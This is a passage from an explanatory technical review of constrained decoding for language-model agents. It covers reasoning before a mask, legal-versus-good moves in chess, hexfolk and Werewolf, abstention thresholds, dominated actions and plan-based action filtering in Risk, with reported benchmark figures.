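| Reason first, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% | 185 |
| Reason first, then mask the formula | 36.7% | 93.7% | 196 |

Masking did not make the models less accurate when they answered immediately. Reasoning first improved accuracy with or without a mask, and every model was most accurate with both, although the gain was sometimes small. Using both also took about seven times as many tokens as masking alone. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 22% to 31% while the average answer grew from about 25 tokens to 131.

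The mask cannot guarantee a valid answer if the model never writes the opening marker or runs out of tokens while reasoning. An agent therefore needs a limit on its reasoning, after which the program inserts the marker.

A model can also reason under a mask that applies from the first token, if the grammar includes a place for reasoning. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues had models translate arguments into formal logic under a grammar that allowed comments. Llama 3.1 8B got 39.4% right under this grammar, 32.0% when it reasoned without a mask, and 46.3% with CRANE. Ma and Hu's logical proofs used comment lines in a similar way.

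*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which uses two passes. The model first writes a draft of its reasoning and answer without constraints. The draft is then added to the prompt, and the same model or another one writes the final answer under a mask. The draft raises the feasible mass, which is the total probability of the permitted tokens, so the mask changes the token probabilities less.

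On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0% and of a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. The ordinary masked answers already listed solution steps, so the gain came from moving the reasoning outside the format, as well as from any extra reasoning in the draft.

The second pass increased running time by 13% to 46% in tests with four models on a fast processor. Extra tokens alone do not explain the improvement. When both methods had a total of 900 tokens on the competition mathematics problems, the one-billion-parameter model got 6.4% right with ordinary masking and 15.8% with a draft. Very short drafts helped less. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 28.6% without a draft, 29.2% with a draft of at most 256 tokens and 34.8% with one of at most 1,024. In chess, the final move takes only a few tokens, so nearly all the extra output would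 be the draft.

Models with built-in hidden reasoning can separate the two stages without a second request. The model writes its working in a part of the output that the user does not see, and the mask applies only to the visible answer. Lee and colleagues compared this with having the model answer freely and then reformat the answer:

| Method | Average gain | Combinations significantly better | Significantly worse |
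|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | 9.2 points | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |
| Answer freely, then reformat | 6.8 points | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 |

Hidden reasoning gave larger gains but was riskier, especially on logic puzzles. Reformatting roughly doubled the number of tokens. Hidden reasoning can use far more when a model thinks at length, as o3 did in Kolasani and colleagues' chess tests.

Letting a model reason before a mask applies may not prevent all of the accuracy loss from the mask. In one test in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a small reasoning model solved 63.2% of the competition problems in free text but 51.2% when it reasoned freely and a mask then applied to its answer. The score was 62.6% when the reasoning was again unconstrained but a different model of the same size converted the first model's draft under a mask. One possible explanation is that the second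 model was better at writing the required format.

### When the move departs from the reasoning

A model can also reach a correct solution in its reasoning and then give a wrong final answer. In draft-conditioned decoding, where the model writes a draft and then produces the final answer in a second pass, the final answer was correct in only 73% to 84% of the cases where the draft was correct, depending on the model. When the draft was wrong, the final answer was correct at most 3.3% of the time.

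Copying a chess move should be easier than rewriting a mathematical solution, so a chess agent would probably lose fewer correct answers this way. But its reasoning may end in an illegal move. If ChatGPT-5 had reasoned its way to Rxe7+ and a mask had then changed the move to Rxc7, the game record would contain the reasoning for a move the agent did not play, and a reader could easily mistake it for the reason behind Rxc7.

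A safer design first checks the move named in the reasoning with a validator and applies the mask only on the last attempt, when the alternative is a forfeit or a random move. This uses extra tokens only when the model proposes an illegal move, and the program can record how often the final move differs from the one the model reached in its reasoning.

Another option is to write several drafts and take the majority answer. With five drafts per problem, this scored 50.0% with a three-billion-parameter model and 39.4% with an eight-billion-parameter one. Choosing the draft with the highest feasible mass scored 47.0% and 35.2%, barely better than using a single draft, so a draft that is easy to convert into a valid answer is not necessarily a good one. A chess program could discard drafts that end in illegal moves before counting votes, but five drafts would still need about five times as many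 tokens as one.

### From mathematics to games

These experiments test mathematics, science and logic, and most constrain how an answer is presented. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to constraints that encode correctness. A list of legal chess moves is such a constraint because it rules out every illegal move, while requiring JSON does not rule out any wrong answer to an equation. Banerjee and colleagues tested a mask closer to the chess example, which excluded formulas with undefined variables. It helped slightly more than it hurt, even when the models could not reason first.

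How much the model loses by not reasoning first will also vary within a game. Recapturing after an opponent takes a piece may require little thought, while a sacrifice may depend on several replies in sequence. Similarly, in the SO-Arena results, reasoning first helped a great deal in mathematics but little or not at all in tool use.

Ma and Hu's chess games cannot show how much a mask harms reasoning, because their players had no room to reason, with or without a mask. Repeating Banerjee and colleagues' four-way comparison on a fixed set of chess positions, with Stockfish grading the moves, would separate the effects of reasoning and masking. The unmasked versions would need retries after illegal moves. Otherwise, the test would again mostly measure legality.

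How much reasoning a mask prevents also depends on the time allowed per move. JevMan, the Pac-Man benchmark, leaves no time for long reasoning with or without a mask. A chess agent with a minute per move has time to write out its analysis, but masking from the first token would prevent it from doing so.

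## Whether legal moves are good moves

In Ma and Hu's chess games against Stockfish, masking turned almost every loss by illegal move into a loss by checkmate. Stockfish is so strong that losing to it reveals little about how well the masked models chose their moves. A player that picks legal moves at random is a more informative opponent, because a model that can't beat it is choosing no better than chance.

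When Kolasani and colleagues played 44 language models against a random opponent at chess, only reasoning models scored above 50%, and just one model won every game. Liu and colleagues ranked a random player 24th and Qwen3-8B 34th. But forfeits affected both sets of results, so neither isolates move quality. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) examined move quality more directly by comparing the same models with and without a restriction to legal moves.

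### Losing to random play

Lucca wrote a new two-player strategy game, hexfolk, so that no model could have seen its rules or positions in training. Each player starts on a small island with a capital, one warrior and five stars, the currency used to buy units, technologies and buildings. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players see the whole board, and combat involves no luck. A turn can contain several actions and normally ends when the player chooses "end turn". The referee plays "end turn" in place of any malformed, illegal or late action.

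Before the test games, Lucca recorded the questions and the expected answers. One expected answer was that small models would beat random play when restricted to legal moves, but do about as well as random play when answering freely. Lucca called one player better than another only if the 95% confidence intervals of their win rates did not overlap.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B. In the free version, they wrote an action as JSON. In the restricted version, they saw a numbered list of legal actions and could answer only with one of the numbers. Each version played 50 games against the random player and 50 against a "rule player", which follows a short list of priorities, such as capturing a city if possible and then making any winning attack.

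| Model and version | Invalid actions | Beat random | Lost to random | Beat rule player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free | 98% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, restricted | 0% | 10% | 74% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, free | 98% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, restricted | 0% | 2% | 94% | 0% |

The restriction did help. Restricted Llama won 41 of 50 games against unrestricted Llama, mainly because the unrestricted version hardly ever took a valid action. Three quarters of its invalid actions were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, although the prompt included the rule that the city had to be empty.

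But the random player beat both restricted models, contrary to what Lucca had expected. The models' choices among legal moves therefore seem to have been worse than random.

Lucca ran a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a local computer, and it did no better, winning 4% of its games against the random player. Qwen 2.5 7B won 30% and lost 40%, but 50 games are too few to tell from that difference which player was better.

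### Short turns and the first option on the list

The restricted models often ended their turns early. If a player takes $a$ other actions per turn on average, "end turn" makes up a share

$$\frac{1}{a+1}$$

of its choices. Llama took 0.9 other actions per turn and Ministral 0.4, so "end turn" made up 52% and 71% of their choices. The random player took 2.8 other actions per turn against them. The models left their units at home and typically finished a turn with 20 or 32 stars unspent, compared with 6 for the random player. In a game that rewards expansion, this would put them behind an opponent that moves aimlessly but keeps moving.

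Lucca looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test. The explanation also can't be complete, because Qwen took 2.7 other actions per turn but failed to beat the random player.

Another possible cause was the order of the list, which always put "end turn" last. Lucca had the two local models play again with the list shuffled at every decision. Llama's win rate against the random player rose from 4% to 18%, and Qwen's fell from 30% to 22%. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and the random player still won more games than either model.

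The order of the options did affect the models' choices, though. Against the random player, Llama chose the first option in 66% of its decisions with the original order and 62% with shuffled lists, whereas picking evenly would have given 27% and 22%. Qwen's preference for the first option was weaker. A model that habitually picks the first option from a shuffled list plays almost at random, which may be why shuffling seemed to help Llama.

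Lucca expected shuffling to reduce the share of "end turn" by at least 10 percentage points, but reports that the share rose for both models. Most of Llama's rise comes from comparing games against different opponents. In games against the random player only, Llama's share was 38% before shuffling and 40% after. Qwen's rose from 27% to 47%, so moving "end turn" away from the bottom of the list made Qwen pass much more often.

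### Two decision models and a fast search

Lucca also tested two decision models, Google's gemini-decision-1 and Bespoke Labs' Nimble v4max, and neither made an invalid move. The table compares them with the "one-step player", a search program that makes no model calls. It tries every legal action on a copy of the game and keeps the one with the best immediate result.

| Player | Beat random | Beat one-step player | Beat rule player | Typical time per decision |
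|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-decision-1 | 80% | 22% | 0% | 367 ms |
| Nimble v4max | 100% | 64% | 40% | 348 ms |
| Search program | 100% | 89% | 95% | 61 ms |

The two decision models used the same interface and were both guaranteed to make legal moves, but they played very differently. Nimble took about five actions per turn besides "end turn" and usually spent nearly all its stars. It lost 54% of its 50 games against the rule player, but that is too few games to establish that it is weaker.

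The search program takes a shortlist of actions and simulates each one five turns ahead, with simple computer players on both sides. It never played the decision models directly, but it did far better than they did against the same opponents, in about a sixth of the time. There is therefore little reason to use either model in a hexfolk agent that only has to make strong, legal moves.

*Legal Is Not Good* is a preprint by one independent researcher about one game, hexfolk. With 50 games per pairing, a win rate can be off by as much as 13 percentage points. The restricted models had to answer with a number immediately, so some of their weakness may come from being unable to reason first. Lucca could not afford to test frontier models, which may play much better.

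### Reading the state correctly and still choosing badly

A model may choose badly because it misreads the position, as ChatGPT-5 did when it overlooked the bishop, or because it reads the position correctly but decides poorly. Li, Krishnan and Padman tried to separate these causes when they measured the speed and accuracy of seventeen fast systems and one reasoning model. For each state, they asked which action to take and asked separately about facts such as whether the last action had succeeded and what the agent was carrying.

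In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The questions may have missed a fact that mattered, so this result alone does not show that the systems knew the facts and still chose badly. Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore built 1,200 states in which four facts and an ordered list of rules fully determined the right action.

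Jev chose correctly in 79% of these states when it worked from the record of events, and in all of them when it received only the facts. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts to the record raised its accuracy to 97%. A short program that applied the rules to those answers was right 99.6% of the time. Jev could therefore read the facts from the record and could apply the rules, but it often failed when it had to do both in one pass.

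Facts helped less in more natural tasks. In 644 states from a household text game, listing the relevant facts raised Jev's accuracy by 5 percentage points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching or cooling an object, raised it by 16. Without help, Jev chose the right sub-goal in only 67% of the states. A list of legal actions includes neither the relevant facts nor the next sub-goal. The agent can learn from it that opening the fridge is allowed, but not whether that is the next useful step.

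The systems also tended to make the same errors. Fourteen of the fast systems were right more than half the time, yet all fourteen chose wrongly in the same 141 states despite getting every fact right. If their errors had been unrelated, there should have been no such states. A vote among several decision models would not have corrected these errors, and even the reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose correctly in only 40% of these states.

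Most of the errors did little damage. In the household game, 86% to 90% of errors added at most one step. Some actions that the benchmark counted as wrong were as good as the official answer, including nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's supposed errors in a cooking game. In that game, however, 6% of the fast systems' errors after a correct reading made the task impossible, as did 20% of their errors after a misreading.

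### Legal actions that lead nowhere

An agent can also fail by repeating harmless actions. Yu and colleagues describe a task in which Jev had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Using only legal actions, it put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave until it reached the limit of 100 actions.

Repetition here means taking the same action at least three times in the same observed state. In MapReader, a game about finding and delivering objects using a map, Jev completed all 36 tasks without repetition and 3 of the 64 with it.

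One remedy is to extend the mask to block any action the agent has already taken twice in the current state. In MapReader, this reduced excess repetitions from 5,462 to 37 and raised Jev's success rate from 39% to 62%. But the agent must still find a useful action among those that remain. When a reasoning language model took over for up to two actions after each loop, the success rate was between 97% and 100%, depending on the model.

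Blocking repeated actions can also push an agent towards worse ones. In 100 cooking games, it raised Jev's successes from 54 to 66, but games lost through an irreversible action rose from 3 to 13, because Jev was no longer stuck in loops that had kept it from ruining ingredients.

Switching models only after a loop is too late to fix irreversible mistakes. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 cooking games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it took over from Jev after loops. In each of the other 17, Jev had already taken an irreversible action. Yu and colleagues suggest checking for such actions before they happen, which would require a rule engine that can identify which actions destroy something the task needs.

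### What a valid action can mean

A mask compares text with a set of permitted texts, so it controls the form of an action. Whether the action is appropriate usually depends on facts outside the text. For example, a grammar can require a payment to name an existing account, but the agent may still name the wrong one.

In Werewolf, a legal move can hurt the agent's own side. The validator lets the witch poison any player the rules permit. In 200 games run by Gao and colleagues, the witch used the poison 29 times and killed a player on her own side 22 times. In another 200 games, where each agent's prompt included estimates of the other players' roles, she used it 11 times and killed a player on her own side 4 times. These numbers are small, and Gao and colleagues do not claim that the content of the estimates caused the improvement. But the system almost never had to correct an illegal action,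 so measuring only legality would have made these agents look nearly faultless.

The rule engine could block every mistaken poisoning, but only by revealing the secret roles that the witch is supposed to work out.

Free-form messages are even harder to control. A werewolf may falsely claim to be the seer, who can check other players' identities, and that claim is legal and correctly formatted. A mask could forbid certain phrases or require a template, but it could not check whether the message was true.

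*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) argues that restricting an agent to a short list of approved statements may exclude important strategies, and that opponents could exploit the agent with statements outside the list. Deception is part of Werewolf, so a false message may be the best move. In customer service, the freedom to send false messages would let an agent promise a refund the company does not offer.

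### When none of the options is right

*Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out that a decision model's probabilities cover only the options in the request, so the model may give one of them a high probability even when all are wrong.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) measured how confident decision models were with every correct option removed from their lists. Their average confidence in the option they chose was still 49% to 71% on a set of general-knowledge questions, and 74% to 87% on questions about choosing tools and about cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

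Adding "none of the above" helped when the other options were obviously unrelated, and the models chose it in 93% to 100% of those lists. They chose it in 79% to 88% of general-knowledge lists with plausible wrong answers, but in only 7% to 37% of the court-case lists. Such an option is therefore least reliable when the wrong answers look most plausible. Its wording may also matter, because the model in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) learned one fixed description of "none of these" from each source of training data and was not trained on paraphrases.

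An agent can decline to choose in two ways. It can pass, which is a move in some games, such as "end turn" in hexfolk, and gives the opponent a turn. It can also abstain, which hands the decision to a person or a stronger program, and the rule engine never receives the abstention as a move. A chess program can therefore let the model abstain, even though chess has no passing move.

How readily a model should abstain depends on what a mistake costs. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tells models that a correct answer earns 4 points, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs 0.5, 1 or 2. With reward $r$, penalty $c$ and probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile on average when

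$$pr - (1-p)c > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

With these scores, a model should answer if it is more than 11%, 20% or 33% sure, so even a weak guess is often worth making. If the penalty for a mistake is twenty times the reward for a success, the threshold rises to about 95%.

Such a threshold works only if an action's probability reflects its quality. In hexfolk, gemini-decision-1 gave its chosen action an average probability of 22%, and Nimble gave its own 16%. Each model's average was slightly lower in the games it won. Several good actions in a long list may split the probability, so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean an action is bad. With a 95% threshold, both models would have abstained almost all the time.

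Models can also overuse a safe option. The small language models in hexfolk passed while they still had units to move and stars to spend. GPT-6.1 Sol was similarly cautious in Li, Krishnan and Padman's customer-service tasks. It wrote to the customer in 16.7% of cases where it should have used a tool, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed. Four of the strongest fast systems did so in 2.8% to 7.0% of these cases.

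Adding an escape option does not necessarily affect how a model chooses among the other options. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that a neutral option rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points. Games may differ, because passing can be a strong move or a disastrous one. A designer therefore needs to measure how often a model passes when a good action is available and how often it acts when none is.

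### Removing dominated actions

A mask can exclude some bad moves if the engine has information about their consequences. The clearest case is a dominated action. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B while its opponent chooses between X and Y. The table shows the agent's payoffs:

| | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 2 | 1 |

Action A is better than action B against X and equally good against Y, so A dominates B. An ordinary legality mask would allow both actions, but an engine with access to the payoffs could remove B without predicting what the opponent will do.

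If B earned 2 against Y instead of 1, neither action would be dominated. Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent plays X. A then earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ on average, and B earns 2, so A is better only if $p$ is above one half. To remove the worse action, the engine would have to predict what the opponent will play.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all 144 distinct two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Dominated actions in these games can be identified from the payoffs alone, without a language model's judgement. In 72 of the games, one of the agent's actions is better than the other against both of the opponent's choices, so a dominance mask would remove the worse action. The mask would remove nothing in the other 72 games.

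Dominated actions are harder to identify in games with several moves, where a strategy is a complete plan for the game. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that finding a dominated strategy does not justify removing its actions, because a good strategy may use some of them. An action is strictly dominated at a given point if some strategy that never uses it there always does better than every strategy that uses it there, so checking for dominance requires comparing whole strategies.

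Some games allow simpler checks for bad moves. In Hanabi, players cooperate to lay cards in order but cannot see their own hands. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) lists two dominated moves: discarding a card that the player knows is playable, and playing a card that the player knows is unplayable. A program can detect both from the player's own information. These checks cover only a move's immediate effect, so a designer would still have to decide whether either move could ever be useful later in the game.

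Dominance also depends on whose payoffs the engine uses. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a dominance mask would remove cooperation from both agents' lists. Both would then earn 1 instead of 3. A designer who cares about the agents' joint result has to include it in the payoffs.

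### From correct syntax to best play

A mask can exclude more bad actions only if the engine behind it has more information:

| What the mask enforces | What it excludes in chess | What the engine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "I'll take the rook" | The agreed format |
| Types | A move to "j9", which is not a square | The kinds of value allowed in each place |
| Legality | Rxe7+ with a bishop in the way | The rules and the current position |
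| No dominated actions | A move that gives up a certain win when another gives checkmate at once | The payoffs and the possible replies |
| Best play | Every move except the best | A solution to the game |

Choosing a good move is much harder than finding a legal one. A chess program can list the legal moves almost instantly, but nobody has solved chess. A simple dominance check would miss many bad moves, such as Rxc7 from the casual game, which would have won a bishop for nothing if Black had overlooked the recapture. An engine can reject that move only by judging Black's likely or best reply.

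In practice, a program would use estimates. Let $\hat{V}(a)$ be an engine's estimate of the chance of winning after move $a$. The mask could allow only moves within a margin $\tau$ of the best one:

$$A_\tau(s) = \{\, a \in L(s) : \max_{b \in L(s)} \hat{V}(b) - \hat{V}(a) \le \tau \,\}$$

With a margin just under 30 percentage points, this filter would remove every move that is a blunder by the Lichess definition, based on Stockfish's evaluations. As the margin shrinks towards zero, only the top-rated moves remain, so Stockfish is effectively choosing the move and the language model only breaks ties.

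A wide margin can still be useful if the model is meant to do something besides win, such as play in a particular style or teach a beginner. Many agents work in environments with no equivalent of Stockfish. Their designers may be able to identify a few disastrous actions in advance, such as deleting the only copy of a file, without being able to rank the rest. A mask can block those actions and let the model choose among the others.

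### Narrowing the list with the model's own plan

The information that narrows the list can also come from the model. Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, have a language model turn a strategy into pairs of intentions and constraints. An intention might be to reinforce a border, and its constraint to place five troops in a particular territory. The constraint becomes a test $\kappa$ that returns 1 for actions that fit the plan and 0 for the rest, which leaves

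$$A_\kappa(s) = \{\, a \in A(s) : \kappa(a) = 1 \,\}$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$. A tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions, then considers only actions in the smaller set. If none of the model's proposed actions passes the test, the program goes back to the legal ones.

Alrashedy and colleagues tested this on placing troops at the start of Risk, a board game about conquering territories. They had 1,053 strategies that people had described in words, along with the placements those people had made. The score measures how far the program's placement was from the person's, so lower is better:

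| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Tree search | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Tree search with constraints | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The constraints improved tree search a great deal, but unconstrained tree search had done worse than a direct prompt, so the gain over a direct prompt was modest. In a smaller test on 100 examples, applying the constraints during the search scored 0.75 and took 9.8 seconds, while filtering the results afterwards scored 0.86 and took 13.6 seconds. All these scores measure agreement with a person's plan, so they do not show whether the placements would win more games.

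A plan can also exclude the best move. Alrashedy and colleagues report that some constraints misrepresented the strategy and others were so strict that they removed good actions. When they deliberately changed the troop numbers in up to 30% of the constraints, results gradually worsened.

Evidence from other agents also suggests caution about making an agent act on a weak judgement. Gao and colleagues told their Werewolf agents more firmly to act against the player they suspected most. The villagers' side won 36% of 80 games, compared with 41% under the milder instruction, a difference well within the margin of error. One likely reason the firmer instruction didn't help is that the agents often suspected their top two players almost equally.

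In the household tasks, Jev named the wrong next sub-goal in a third of the states. A mask built from its answers would have steered it towards the wrong task in those states, and could have blocked the right action. Returning to the full legal list would not reliably correct this, because the program returns to it only when no proposed action fits the plan, and some legal action usually fits even a wrong plan.
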